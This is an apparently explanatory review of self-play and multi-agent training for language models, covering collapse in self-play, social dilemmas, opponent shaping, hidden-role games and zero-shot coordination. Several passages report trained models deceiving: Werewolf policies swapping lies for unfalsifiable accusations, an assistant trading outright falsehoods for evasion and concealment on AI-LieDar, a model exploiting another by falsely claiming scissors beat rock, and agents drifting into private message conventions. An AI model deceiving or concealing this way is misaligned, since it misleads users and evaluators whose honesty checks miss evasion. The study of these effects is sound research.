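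Training only on games raised a raw 4-billion-parameter model's average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 34.0 to 44.5 per cent. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised it to 43.4, and training the model to copy 25,000 games by a stronger model raised it to 39.7. Much of this gain probably comes from learning to work through a problem at all, as with maths training. A Llama model that already followed instructions improved by only 2.0 points.

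### When both copies settle into the same habits

Evenly matched players can still produce the same result every time. In *Breaking the Impasse*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained models on three conversational games, in which players tried to trick each other into saying a secret word, traded five kinds of goods, or bargained over a fixed sum of money. With existing self-play methods, copies of the model tended to fall into similar habits until nearly every game ended the same way. The running average of results then equals the result of nearly every game, so the advantages are close to zero and the model stops changing.

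In the trading game, the training reward and the length of the games grew normally while the model's win rate against an outside opponent, Gemini 2.0, collapsed. A developer who watches only the training curves can miss such a collapse.

To detect the problem, Wang and colleagues measure how varied the results are:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 3} \sum_{o} p_o \log p_o$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of games that end in a win, a draw or a loss. If each happens a third of the time, $H$ is 1. If 98 per cent are draws and the rest are split evenly between wins and losses, $H$ is about 0.10. Their method, DEPT, also keeps a fast and a slow running average of the score. When the two averages agree and $H$ is low, it compares common results with a high baseline and rare results with a low one. Suppose a player's fast average has ranged from −0.4 to 0.5 during training, and now nearly every game is a draw.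 At full strength, a draw gets an advantage of 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 instead of zero, and a rare win gets 1 − (−0.4) = 1.4.

A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way won 56.7 per cent of secret-word games against three outside models, compared with 45.9 per cent for the best alternative method. It won 32.4 per cent of trading games, compared with 20.7, and 34.1 per cent of bargaining games, compared with 27.9. But the method responds to predictability, which can also be a sign of good play. Perfect tic-tac-toe players always draw, so the correction would push them towards mistakes.

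The rules of the trading game also limit what it can teach about coordination. The player with the more valuable holdings wins, so if two players start with holdings of equal value and a trade adds 5 to one side and 8 to the other, the player who gained 5 loses because of a deal that made it better off. A model trained on this score learns to end up with more than its opponent, and the score doesn't reward it for finding deals that are good for both sides.

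### Common-interest games

When all players receive the same score, an agent trained by self-play loses the protection against strangers that it has in zero-sum games, because a partner who plays differently from its copy can lower everyone's score. Self-play also gives no basis for choosing between equally good solutions. Two copies that always propose the earliest free slot book as many meetings as two that always propose the latest, so training can settle on either rule, and an unfamiliar partner may follow the other.

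Self-play can also settle on a solution that is worse for everyone than another available one. In the stag hunt, two hunters who both go after a stag get the most, but one who does so alone gets less than a hunter who goes after a hare. Hare is the safer choice while each player is unsure what the other will do. In Garcia Segura and colleagues' experiments, 90 per cent of runs with two ordinary learners ended with both hunting hare, and the average payoff over all runs was 1.30 per player per round. In runs with a player trained to influence the other's learning, both ended up hunting stag, and the average payoff was 3.96.

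*MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and Hanabi, with the model playing every role. Hanabi is a common-interest game in which players see each other's cards but not their own, and must use a limited set of hints to play them in the right order. The reward was 1 for each card the team played correctly in Hanabi, the number of chips won or lost in poker, and up to 2 for winning at tic-tac-toe, plus small adjustments for format and length. The advantage of each turn was the sum of the rewards from that turn onwards, minus the average for that role, so a late blunder wasn't credited with points the team had already scored.

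A 4-billion-parameter model trained on all three games improved by 28.7 per cent on a harder poker game and by 22.9 per cent on a harder version of Hanabi. The model played Hanabi with copies of itself, so its score doesn't measure how well it cooperates with other partners. Yuan and colleagues also put their models into existing systems where several agents debate or work together on questions. The gains averaged 3.5 points over seven benchmarks, and the largest was 10.0 points on the AIME maths competition. AIME has 30 questions, so that gain amounts to three more right answers.

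### How independent learners slide into mutual defection

Most coordination tasks are mixed-motive games, in which the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. In a scheduling version, each assistant can either report its user's calendar honestly (cooperate) or invent conflicts to get a better slot (defect). The usual payoffs, as in *Skill Issue* (2026), are as follows, with Ruth's points first.

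| | Tomas's assistant is honest | Tomas's assistant invents conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruth's assistant is honest** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Ruth's assistant invents conflicts** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Tomas's assistant is honest with probability $q$, honesty earns Ruth's assistant $3q$ points on average and inventing conflicts earns $5q + (1 - q) = 1 + 4q$. Inventing conflicts is therefore better by $1 + q$ whatever the other side does, so each update makes Ruth's assistant more likely to invent them. The same is true for Tomas's assistant. When both are honest 80 per cent of the time, they average 2.76 points each. The average falls to 1.56 when both are honest 20 per cent of the time, and to 1 when neither is ever honest. Both learners end up worse off than when they started, even though each makes the best change available to it at every step.

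Copies of the same model also drift towards defection, because training still rewards each player's moves according to that player's own score. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained several open models through self-play on repeated games of this kind. They renamed the moves A and B so that the models would not recognise the prisoner's dilemma. The models cooperated more at first than selfish players would, but all of them drifted towards defection. Garcia Segura and colleagues' two ordinary learners also ended at exactly 1 point each.

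Piche and colleagues also built a game called Trust-and-Split, in which two players divide ten coins each round. Each player sees only its own rock, paper or scissors hand. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other, so the players have to talk to find out who values the coins more. If the player with the losing hand gives up all the coins, the pair earns 100 points, or 50 each on average as the roles change. If both claim all the coins, they split them and average 27.5 points each. After ordinary training, the models truthfully told each other their hands and then both claimed all the coins.

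### Reciprocity

A player can protect itself without giving up on cooperation if the game repeats. Tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and then copies the other side's last move. Grim trigger cooperates until the other side defects once, then defects forever. As *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) notes, cooperation can be the best choice for a patient player when nobody knows how many rounds are left. Let $\gamma$ be the chance that another round follows. Against grim trigger, steady cooperation is at least as good as defecting if

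$$\frac{3}{1-\gamma} \ge 5 + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

which holds when $\gamma$ is at least one half. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, cooperation earns 30 points on average and defection 14. Tit-for-tat forgives, so a partner can alternate between exploiting it and making peace, and cooperation beats that only if $\gamma$ is at least two thirds.

A model learns the value of cooperating only if its partner already retaliates, so self-play between two models that have not yet learned to retaliate doesn't teach it. The scoring rule can also remove the incentive to cooperate. In *Skill Issue*, the player with the higher total after ten rounds wins, so ten rounds of mutual cooperation produce a 30–30 draw. Tit-for-tat can't win under this rule because its total never exceeds its opponent's. The payoffs within each round are mixed-motive, but scoring a model on winning makes the overall game zero-sum.

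Adding the two players' scores removes the incentive to defect, but it makes an agent easy to exploit, as the earlier bargaining experiments suggested. Piche and colleagues measured this directly in Trust-and-Split.

| How the agent was trained | Points with its own copy | Points against an agent trained on its own score |
|---|---|---|
| Its own score | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Both players' scores added | 49.9 | 17.5 (the opponent got 50.6) |
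| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 (the opponent got 30.0) |

### Opponent shaping

Advantage Alignment, the method in the last row, is a form of opponent shaping, which trains an agent to take account of how its behaviour will change what the other side does. An earlier method, LOLA, calculated the effect of each move on the opponent's next learning step and found tit-for-tat on its own. The computation grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for language models. Advantage Alignment replaces it with an extra term in the advantage:

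$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma\, A^2_t \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{\,t-k} A^1_k$$

Here $A^1_t$ is the advantage of the agent's own move at time $t$, $A^2_t$ is the other player's advantage, $\gamma$ discounts distant rounds and $\beta$ sets the strength of the effect. The sum measures how well things have gone for the agent so far. Suppose a concession by Ruth's assistant has an advantage of −0.5 for that assistant and 1 for Tomas's, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 1. If the earlier rounds add up to 2, the concession gets −0.5 + 2 = 1.5 and becomes more likely. If they add up to −2, it gets −2.5 and becomes less likely, so the agent learns to be generous to partners who have treated it well.

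In the prisoner's dilemma, where full cooperation earns 3 points, agents trained this way averaged 2.96 when playing copies of themselves. Without the extra term, they averaged 1. Piche and colleagues then froze an agent trained with Advantage Alignment on Trust-and-Split and trained a new model to earn as much as possible from it. The new model learned to cooperate. A new model trained the same way against GPT-OSS-120B at a low reasoning setting learned to exploit it, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock, which GPT-OSS-120B accepted.

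The method is fragile. Two of eight training runs ended in defection, and all three runs on a model from a different family broke down into malformed text. In one game the agents also needed practice against earlier versions of themselves. Without it they fell back to the selfish result, but the practice did not help without the extra term. The trained agents also exploited partners who cooperated unconditionally.

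Opponent shaping can also serve purely selfish ends. In Garcia Segura and colleagues' method, ShapeLLM, the opponent updates after each of five games and the shaper only after all five, so the shaper's reward includes the effects of what the opponent has learned. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper earned 3.96 points per round by teaching the opponent to keep cooperating while the shaper defected. The opponent earned 0.10, far less than the 1 point it would have earned from mutual defection. When the researchers changed the shaper's payoffs so that it gained most from mutual cooperation, the shaper taught the opponent to cooperate, and both ended up better off.

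Both studies used two players and small models, and the shaper could only choose between two moves, without conversation. Shaping also requires a partner that is still training. Tomas's assistant may never update its weights while dealing with Ruth's, although Tomas will remember how Ruth treated him.

### One model in every role

*One Model, All Roles* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applies self-play to open conversation. In its system, OMAR, one model speaks for every participant, and each participant receives a reward when the conversation ends. In SOTOPIA's role-played scenarios, GPT-5 set the reward by grading the transcript, so the reward has the weaknesses of judge-based training. In Werewolf, where two or more players are secretly werewolves and the others try to vote them out, the reward came from the game's rules. Each player on the winning side earned 1, reduced by 25 per cent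 if the player had been eliminated.

In SOTOPIA, a trained 7-billion-parameter model outscored the untrained one more clearly than a model trained with Sotopia-RL did. A judge graded both. In Werewolf, the werewolves' win rate rose from about 55 to 72 per cent when the trained model played them. Jiang and colleagues had to measure progress against the untrained model, because self-play scores needn't rise in scenarios with opposing goals, where one copy's gain is the other's loss.

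Rewarding wins in Werewolf wasn't enough by itself. One side wins every game however badly both play, so nonsense from the winning side earns as much reward as a good argument. Jiang and colleagues therefore first trained the model on games by human experts. They also used GPT-5 as a judge to check each message for sense, format and repetition, and gave no turn-level credit to messages that failed. Training broke down easily without these measures.

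### Hidden-role games with a win-or-lose reward

*Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, November 2026) shows that a win-or-lose reward can teach social play without a judge, and that self-play isn't the best way to do it. The researchers trained models on Werewolves and two other games from SocialGym, a collection of social games whose rules determine the winner. In Undercover, two players have a slightly different secret word from the rest. In Insider, one player secretly knows the word that the others are trying to guess. In all three games, a majority tries to find a hidden minority. The researchers kept three similar games for testing.

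Training had two stages. The model, usually with 4 billion parameters, first learned to copy the turns of winning players in 292 games played by stronger models. The researchers then trained it with GRPO, using win-or-lose rewards and a penalty for unreadable moves. For each update, they fixed 36 starting positions and played each one eight times with the same seating, so no attempt at a position could do better than the others just by getting an easier role. In the main version, the model being trained played one seat. Its teammates were frozen copies of the model from the first stage, and Gemma-3-27B, an older but much stronger model, played the other side.

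In the tests, the policy played every seat on one team against Gemma, over 360 deals from trained games and 360 from held-out games. The untrained model won 33.3 per cent of the trained games and 38.6 per cent of the held-out ones. Training the model to copy winners raised these win rates to 56.7 and 39.7 per cent. The results of reinforcement learning then depended on which seats the policy played.

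| Seats the policy played in training | Trained games won | Held-out games won |
|---|---|---|
| One seat, with frozen teammates | 81.1% after 180 updates | 54.4% after 180 updates |
| All seats on one team | 80.3% after 180 updates | 46.7% after 120 updates |
| All seats on both teams (self-play) | 68.6% after 40 updates | 42.8% after 40 updates |

Self-play did as well as the other versions at first. After 40 updates it beat Gemma about as often as the single-seat policy did, though it had never played Gemma. But near update 90 its messages grew until they hit the length limit, and restarting the run didn't help. All 12 single-seat runs finished without a collapse. A plausible reason is that frozen teammates and a fixed opponent keep the conversation intelligible, whereas in self-play every speaker can drift at once. The comparison can't separate the effects of the teammates and the opponent,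 because self-play changes both. The result is also in some tension with SPIRAL, in which training against a fixed opponent did worse than self-play, though SPIRAL's games had two players and much less conversation.

The held-out advantage of single-seat training is less certain than it looks in the table. The 54.4 per cent comes from the main run's best checkpoint, which the researchers chose using the same held-out games. A repeat of that run reached 51.4 per cent after 60 updates but fell to 38.1 after 180, slightly below its level before reinforcement learning. Ten further runs with half as many games per update averaged 45.8 per cent on held-out games, about the same as the single whole-team run. A typical gain on held-out games is therefore nearer 6 points than 15. The gain on trained games is solid, since the ten runs averaged 75.0 per cent and the repeat reached 81.4.

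### What the players learned

The majority side learned to vote together. In Werewolves, the share of rounds in which the villagers voted unanimously rose from 35 to 64 per cent. They all voted for the same werewolf on the first day in 37 of 60 games, up from 15, and won 36 of those 37. In the games kept out of training, the share of majority votes cast for a hidden player rose from 47 to 64 per cent.

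The players often achieved this by copying each other. In one game the Seer, a villager who can check one player's identity each night, said that two others were "pushing for Shirley to be targeted". The other three villagers repeated the speech word for word, including Shirley, who referred to herself by name. All four voted for one of the accused, who was a werewolf. Repeating a trusted teammate is an efficient way for copies of one model to coordinate a vote, but it might confuse a human teammate. A model judge's rating of how believable the players were had fallen from 6.5 to 5.5 out of 10 by the time copying peaked.

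The majority side's skills also worked against Qwen3.8-27B, an opponent absent from training, and its win rate there rose from 40.8 to 57.2 per cent. The hidden side's win rate rose from 51.9 to 74.4 per cent against Gemma but stayed at 37.5 per cent against Qwen, apparently because the policy had learned which deceptions worked on Gemma.

Hidden players also told outright falsehoods in fewer of their speeches, down from 13 to 8 per cent, and accused players they knew to be innocent in more of them, up from 22 to 34 per cent. An accusation is safer than a false statement of fact because other players can't disprove it from the record of the game. He and colleagues then tested the policy outside the games with AI-LieDar, a set of conversations in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news, such as a fault in a product it is selling.

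| Version | Truthful | Partial lie | Outright falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15.5% | 22.4% | 62.1% |
| After copying winners | 26.2% | 27.2% | 46.6% |
| After 180 updates | 20.8% | 39.1% | 40.1% |
| After 240 updates | 23.9% | 45.3% | 30.8% |

The assistant replaced outright falsehoods with evasion and concealment, and reinforcement learning did not make it more truthful. A developer who counted only provable falsehoods would have recorded a large improvement in honesty.

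Training for too long undid much of the general skill. Between updates 180 and 240, the win rate on trained games rose from 81.1 to 85.6 per cent, while the rate on held-out games fell from 54.4 to 44.7. The policy's speech in the trained games became more formulaic, and nearly all the loss in held-out games came when it played the hidden side. In Resistance, where spies win by sabotaging missions, the share of missions they sabotaged fell from 98 to 60 per cent. In Chameleon, a player who doesn't know the secret word can still win after being caught by guessing it. In one deal, the policy correctly guessed "rabbit" at update 180. On the same deal at update 240, it talked about eating cheese and guessed "moo", its own earlier clue.

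The benefits were also mostly limited to games similar to those the model had practised. Over 17 competitive games, the policy's overall rating rose to about that of GPT-4o, an old model. The improvement came from hidden-role games and, for the 1.7- and 32-billion-parameter versions, from bargaining. Ratings in simple matrix games, bluffing games and broader strategy games didn't change significantly.

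### When winning is too weak a signal

A month earlier, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) had reached a more pessimistic conclusion about win-or-lose rewards in their paper, *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*. They trained a policy in one seat of each of six hidden-role games, alongside fixed models, with a reward of 1 if its side won and 0 if not. In Werewolf, the average reward peaked at about 0.88 and ended near 0.38. There was little sustained improvement in One Night Werewolf or Spyfall. In Avalon, where a hidden team tries to sabotage missions, the average reward rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. The policy did best in Secret Hitler, ending at about 0.63.

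The reward did work for one role in Avalon. The Assassin belongs to the hidden team and can turn the team's defeat into a win by correctly naming Merlin, a player on the other side with secret knowledge. The policy improved steadily when Zhang and colleagues kept it in that role, and it learned to say very little during the game and focus on the guess. For the other roles, a win depends on many players' words and votes, so the final result is weak evidence of how well any one player did.

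Zhang and colleagues then rewarded specific skills. For social reading, the model writes down its beliefs, such as which players are werewolves, and a program compares them with the true roles. If the werewolves are Ann and Bob and the model names Ann and Carl, it scores 0.5 because half of its names are right and it finds half of the werewolves. For social influence, the program checks whether other players' later votes move the way the model intended. Reading improved more reliably than influence. A 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy at identifying teams in Avalon rose from 55 to 78 per cent, while the gain in steering votes ranged from 2.1 to 28.7 points across models.

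Training a whole side on both skills together raised its win rate from about 25 to nearly 100 per cent in six-player Werewolf, and from near zero to between 65 and 75 per cent in Avalon, though winning was not the main reward. In nine-player Werewolf, the trained villagers beat nine opponents in 72 to 96 per cent of games. Blinded evaluators rated these villagers higher than the untrained model's for strategy and coordination, but did not rate them significantly more human-like.

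The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, partly because they measured different things. Zhang and colleagues judged the win-or-lose reward by the average reward during training, which was noisy as the policy moved between roles. He and colleagues compared versions of their policy on the same deals, which makes a moderate improvement easier to see. Their policy also began by copying winners, which had already cut incoherent speech from 17 to 5 per cent, and it practised three games at once. Any of these choices could explain why their reward worked, but they report no runs that remove them one at a time.

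The two studies mostly agree. In both, whole-team training worked well on the games used in training, and a trained side that had to find the hidden players also did well against opponents it had not met in training. The doubts about whole-team training in the November study concern new games, which Zhang and colleagues did not include in their test of the trained villagers.

Rewards for reading and influence can give credit for parts of a conversation, but they rely on a simulator that records the hidden truth. The villagers' influence counted only when it moved votes towards a real werewolf. A real negotiation has no such record, so rewarding influence would give Ruth's assistant just as much credit for talking Tomas into a mistake.

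## Why agents trained together fail with unfamiliar partners

Ruth's assistant will seldom negotiate with a copy of itself. Tomas may use another company's assistant or write his own messages. An agent that has practised only with its copies can fail badly with an unfamiliar partner, even when both sides want the same result, because it relies on conventions, which are arbitrary shared habits that work only if every party follows them. If copies of Ruth's assistant come to use "16:00 is possible" as a polite way of asking for another slot, they will book good meetings with each other, but an unfamiliar partner will book 16:00.

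Researchers measure the problem by comparing agents' self-play score, earned with the partners they trained with, to their cross-play score, earned with agents trained separately. The goal is zero-shot coordination, which means coordinating with a new partner and having no chance to agree on conventions.

### The Cat and Dog game

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) introduces a small game that isolates the problem. Alice sees a pet, which is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, and Bob, behind a barrier, tries to identify it. They share one score. Alice can turn on a light that Bob sees, leave it off, give up 5 points to remove the barrier, or end the game for 1 point. Bob can then guess, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or end the game for half a point.

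If both players take "on" to mean cat, they earn 10 every time. If Alice takes it to mean cat and Bob takes it to mean dog, they lose 10 every time. Removing the barrier earns 10 − 5 = 5 with any sensible partner. If Bob shares Alice's code with probability $p$, signalling earns on average

$$10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10$$

which is better than 5 only if $p$ is above 75 per cent.

| Alice's choice | With the Bob she trained with | With a stranger, either code equally likely |
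|---|---|---|
| Signal with the light | 10 | 0 on average |
| Remove the barrier | 5 | 5 |
| End the game | 1 | 1 |

When Alice and Bob train together, they can agree on a code, so signalling earns 10 and removing the barrier earns 5. Each update makes removing the barrier rarer, and the training score does not reveal the problem. Hu and colleagues ran self-play ten times and paired the Alice from each run with the Bob from every run. About half the pairings scored 10 and half scored −10. Longer training would not help, because every pair that trained together already had the highest possible score.

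### Other-play: randomising the labels

Hu, Lerer and colleagues had proposed a remedy a year earlier in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020). They illustrate it with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine and scores 1.0 in training, but two agents trained separately match only one time in nine, so they average 0.11. The 0.9 lever is the only one strangers can single out.

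Other-play makes an agent train as though its partner used different labels. Self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest average score $J(\pi_A, \pi_B)$. Other-play instead maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\; J\big(\pi_A, \phi(\pi_B)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the set of relabellings that leave the rules and payoffs unchanged, and $\phi$ is one of them drawn at random. In practice, the training program shuffles the labels separately for each player at the start of each game. In Cat and Dog, it would swap "cat" and "dog" for one player half the time. Any light code would then average 0, and training would favour removing the barrier.

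The main test was Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) had proposed it for testing play with both familiar and unfamiliar teammates. A team earns a point for each card it plays in the right order, up to 25, and a hint shows a player all their cards of one colour or one rank. The five colours are interchangeable, so they can be relabelled in 120 ways. A strong self-play method scored 23.97 with its own partners but 2.52 in cross-play. Other-play raised the cross-play score to 15.32, while the self-play score stayed almost the same at 23.93. Without other-play, training the network to predict which of its own cards were playable raised the cross-play score to 17.65. Combining the two methods raised it to 22.07.

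Other-play prevents only conventions that treat interchangeable things differently. One other-play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", an arbitrary convention that other-play allows because it treats all colours alike. Other-play agents also tended to mark playable cards with rank hints. In the 2021 study, they scored 21.77 with each other but 4.05 with an agent that marked playable cards with colour hints.

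The method also needs a list of the game's symmetries, which can be hard to compute. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, avoided the list by training a series of agents at the same time, each learning to respond to the one before it. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) replaced exact symmetries with transformations that preserve the scores of well-trained agents. Eleven of these were enough to produce agents that did well in cross-play.

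Most cross-play tests pair agents from separate runs of the same code, but real developers would not share code. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026), Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues wrote 22 versions of other-play that differed in details such as network type and learning rate. They dropped 11 versions whose agents played badly even with their own partners. In the cooperative game Yokai, agents from the remaining versions scored 4.85 when paired across versions and 4.89 when paired within a version, a difference well within the margin of error. This suggests that small programming differences do little harm, though all 22 versions used the same base algorithm and the study covers one game. Developers must still agree to use other-play, but that one agreement about training replaces many agreements about particular games.

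### Off-belief learning: taking moves literally

Off-belief learning removes conventions by changing how an agent interprets what its partner has done. The agent assumes that all past moves came from a fixed policy $\pi_0$, which at first plays at random, and that everyone will play the new policy $\pi_1$ from now on. If $h$ is everything the agent has seen, the value of its position is

$$V^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim B_{\pi_0}(h)}\big[V^{\pi_1}(s)\big]$$

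Here $B_{\pi_0}(h)$ gives the probability of each possible true state $s$ if earlier moves came from $\pi_0$, and $V^{\pi_1}(s)$ is the average score from that state when everyone follows $\pi_1$.

In Cat and Dog, when Bob sees the light on, he assumes Alice chose at random and would have been equally likely to turn it on for either pet. He therefore learns nothing from the light and takes the half point. Alice expects 0.5 from signalling, 1 from ending the game, and 5 from removing the barrier, because Bob will then see the pet and guess correctly. Although Bob treats Alice's past move as random, Alice must assume that Bob will play well afterward. If she expected him to keep moving at random after she removed the barrier, she would expect to lose nearly 5 points and would end the game instead. Older methods ended the game for this reason, because they respond to a random partner throughout.

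The 2021 paper proves that the method produces one policy for any given starting policy, so agents trained separately should match. But the proof covers turn-based games, and training is noisy in practice. Developers can repeat the process with the new policy as the next $\pi_0$. Level 2 agents then act as if their partners have been giving useful hints, and agents at later levels infer more from each move. The table shows average two-player Hanabi scores.

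| Training method | With its own partner | With separate runs | With the colour-hinting agent | With a copy of human play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

The self-play agents used a different network, so their results are only roughly comparable. Level 1 scored almost 21 out of 25 in Hanabi without conventions, so most of the score does not depend on them. The last few points do, and the higher levels earned those points while agents from separate training runs remained compatible.

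By 2025 the best methods scored above 24 in Hanabi cross-play, but a method that treats its partner's past moves as random also discards any habits the two have formed during play. Trained this way, Ruth's assistant would have to treat Tomas's assistant as an unfamiliar partner in every message.

### Training with varied partners

Training an agent with several partners can still leave it unprepared for unfamiliar ones if the whole group learns together. In the 2020 study, Hu and colleagues also trained a population of agents together on Hanabi, and cross-play stayed poor. Agents that learn together can settle on a common convention, just as two copies can. In the lever game, they would all learn to pull the same 1-point lever.

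Partners trained separately have different conventions. If half of the Bobs in a population read the signal "on" as cat and half as dog, signalling scores zero on average, and Alice should instead remove the barrier that hides the pet from Bob. But a Bob trained by self-play may hardly ever have seen the barrier removed. If he guesses at random even when he can see the pet, removing the barrier scores −5 on average. The partners in the population therefore need experience of unusual situations as well as different conventions.

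Researchers have studied this problem mostly in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and deliver soup. In 2019, Carroll and colleagues found that agents trained by self-play did well together but much worse with people, and that an agent trained with an imitation of human players did better with people. In 2021, Strouse and colleagues at DeepMind trained an agent without human data. They trained many agents separately, saved a frozen copy of each at the start, middle and end of its training, and then trained a new agent with all the copies. The early copies were clumsy partners that got in the way. People scored higher with the new agent than with agents trained by self-play, in a jointly trained population, or with imitations of people, and they preferred playing with it.

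Gessler and colleagues argued in 2025 that many failures in the original Overcooked game came from agents reaching kitchen situations they had never practised. They built a new version in which the cooks have to share private information. Training with varied partners still helps agents handle unfamiliar situations, but success in the original game is weak evidence that an agent can handle a partner who follows different conventions.

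### Staying close to human play

When the unfamiliar partners are people, they already share conventions, and an agent can learn some of them from records. This was clear in the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players control European powers, negotiate alliances and then reveal their moves at the same moment. In 2021, researchers at Facebook used self-play to train an agent from scratch on a version without messages. The agent was superhuman in a two-player zero-sum variant, where a strategy learned through self-play can in theory hold up against any opponent. In the seven-player game, its strategy was incompatible with those of agents trained on human games.

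The remedy was to keep the agent near human behaviour while it looked for better moves. A rule from this work chooses action $a$ with probability

$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

where $\tau(a)$ is how often people would choose the action, $Q(a)$ is its estimated value, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly human habits count. Suppose people choose one move half the time and it is worth 0.5, while another is worth 0.7 but people choose it once in a thousand times. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the agent favours the familiar move by about 68 to 1. With $\lambda$ at 0.02, it favours the unusual one by about 44 to 1.

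Cicero, which Meta released in 2022, played the full game with messages. Its planner used a rule of this kind, and its language model, trained on human players' messages, wrote text to fit the planned moves. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than twice the human players' average and ranked in the top 10 per cent of those who had played more than one game.

*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) applied the same approach to Hanabi and tested it with people who did not know which players were AI agents. Overall, the agents coordinated with unfamiliar partners better than human experts did, but the experts did clearly better than the agents when the partner was an expert. Each group had few games, so these comparisons are rough.

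In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) offer an explanation for the experts' advantage. They calculated how often each card played in Hanabi should fail if the player used only the visible cards and the literal content of hints. The gap between this expected failure rate and the lower actual rate measures how much information players get from conventions. The gap was 1.6 percentage points for off-belief agents at level 1, 21.7 percentage points at level 5 and 26.2 percentage points for people in 425 online games. It does not measure skill, since the level-5 agents had an average score of 24.16 per game and these people 18.52.

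The largest difference was in a convention that the players' community teaches, in which a hint about one card tells the partner to play a different one. When people played an unhinted card straight after a colour hint to another card, only 5.7 per cent of these plays failed, although the chance of failure based on the literal meaning of the hints was 69.6 per cent. Level-5 agents almost never made this play. Agents trained to copy human games kept the conventions that people and off-belief agents share, but lost the ones specific to people.

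Tests that use such copies in place of people could therefore be misleading. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built a Hanabi benchmark around them because tests with real players are expensive and hard to repeat. An agent could do well on this benchmark and still misread an experienced human partner who hints at one card to get another played.

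Removing a convention from a trained agent is also difficult. Fukushima and Puphal stopped level-5 agents from playing a card immediately after a colour hint on it. The average score fell from 24.10 to 22.07, and many of the blocked plays reappeared one turn later. When they blocked the eight most informative kinds of play one at a time, the drops in score added up to 0.77 points. Blocking all eight together lowered the score by 1.84 points, because the agents could no longer use one convention in place of another.

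### Messages that drift away from English

Word meanings are conventions too, and rewarding agents for the final deal does not keep those meanings fixed. In 2017, Lewis and colleagues at Facebook trained negotiating agents on Deal or No Deal, first to copy human negotiations and then by practising against each other. When the researchers updated both agents, the messages diverged from English, and one widely reported transcript repeated "to me" over and over. They therefore froze one agent, updated the other, and mixed in further training on human dialogues. The frozen teammates in the Werewolf experiments probably had a similar effect.

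Drift can happen in ordinary English, so a check for readable text would miss cases like the private use of "16:00 is possible". A developer could detect such cases by giving the transcript to a fresh model or a person, asking what each side had offered, and comparing the answer with what the agents then did.

### Language models as strangers

Current language models learn from much of the same text, so they might share conventions without special training. In November 2026, *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues) tested this on nine small cooperative games. In one set of tests, five models each wrote a program that could play both roles. The researchers then paired one role from one model's program with the other role from another's. They had told the models about this pairing and instructed them to aim for a high score in it.

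The programs still often failed to coordinate. In Cat and Dog they averaged 9.75 when one program played both roles, but −0.51 when the two programs came from different models. Programs written separately by the same model sometimes failed too. Those by Gemini 3 Pro always used the same signaling code and earned 10, while those by Claude Opus 4.5 averaged −7.5, though each figure comes from only three pairings. Many programs put the options in alphabetical order, which matches cat with the first signal, and some put "off" before "on" because 0 comes before 1. In German, however, alphabetical order puts the dog (*Hund*) before the cat (*Katze*).

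Models that chose each move directly had the same difficulty. In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro wrote in its reasoning that neither code was better, then took "on" to mean cat because that was usual. GPT-5.2 described the opposite code as natural. GPT-5.2 did worse when told that its partner was an identical copy. It removed the barrier about 5 per cent of the time, down from about 75 per cent, and otherwise turned the light on for both animals, which gave its partner no information.

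More reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-5 mini's average score in Cat and Dog fell from 3.23 at low reasoning effort to 0.86 at high effort, often because the model reasoned longer and then assumed a shared code that did not exist. Claude Opus 5 improved, removing the barrier in no games at low effort and in 74 per cent at high effort. Stronger models were not reliably better either. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the barrier in at most 11 per cent of games, far less often than the older GPT-5.2. Qwen3-14B nearly always made the safe choice, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned on the light regardless of which animal it saw.

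Hayler and colleagues then gave every model the same short written principles. Under these principles, a model had to reject any plan that relied on a signalling code or a division of roles that could be swapped for an equally good one. The method resembles other-play, but uses an instruction instead of shuffled labels. The table shows the programs' average scores in five of the games.

| Game | One program in both roles | Programs by different models | Different models, with shared principles |
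|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 9.75 | −0.51 | 4.46 |
| A ten-round version of Cat and Dog | 96.33 | 25.49 | 36.23 |
| Swapping places in a narrow tunnel | −11.47 | −21.83 | −15.96 |
| A small card game with two equally good codes | 9.87 | 9.53 | 7.10 |
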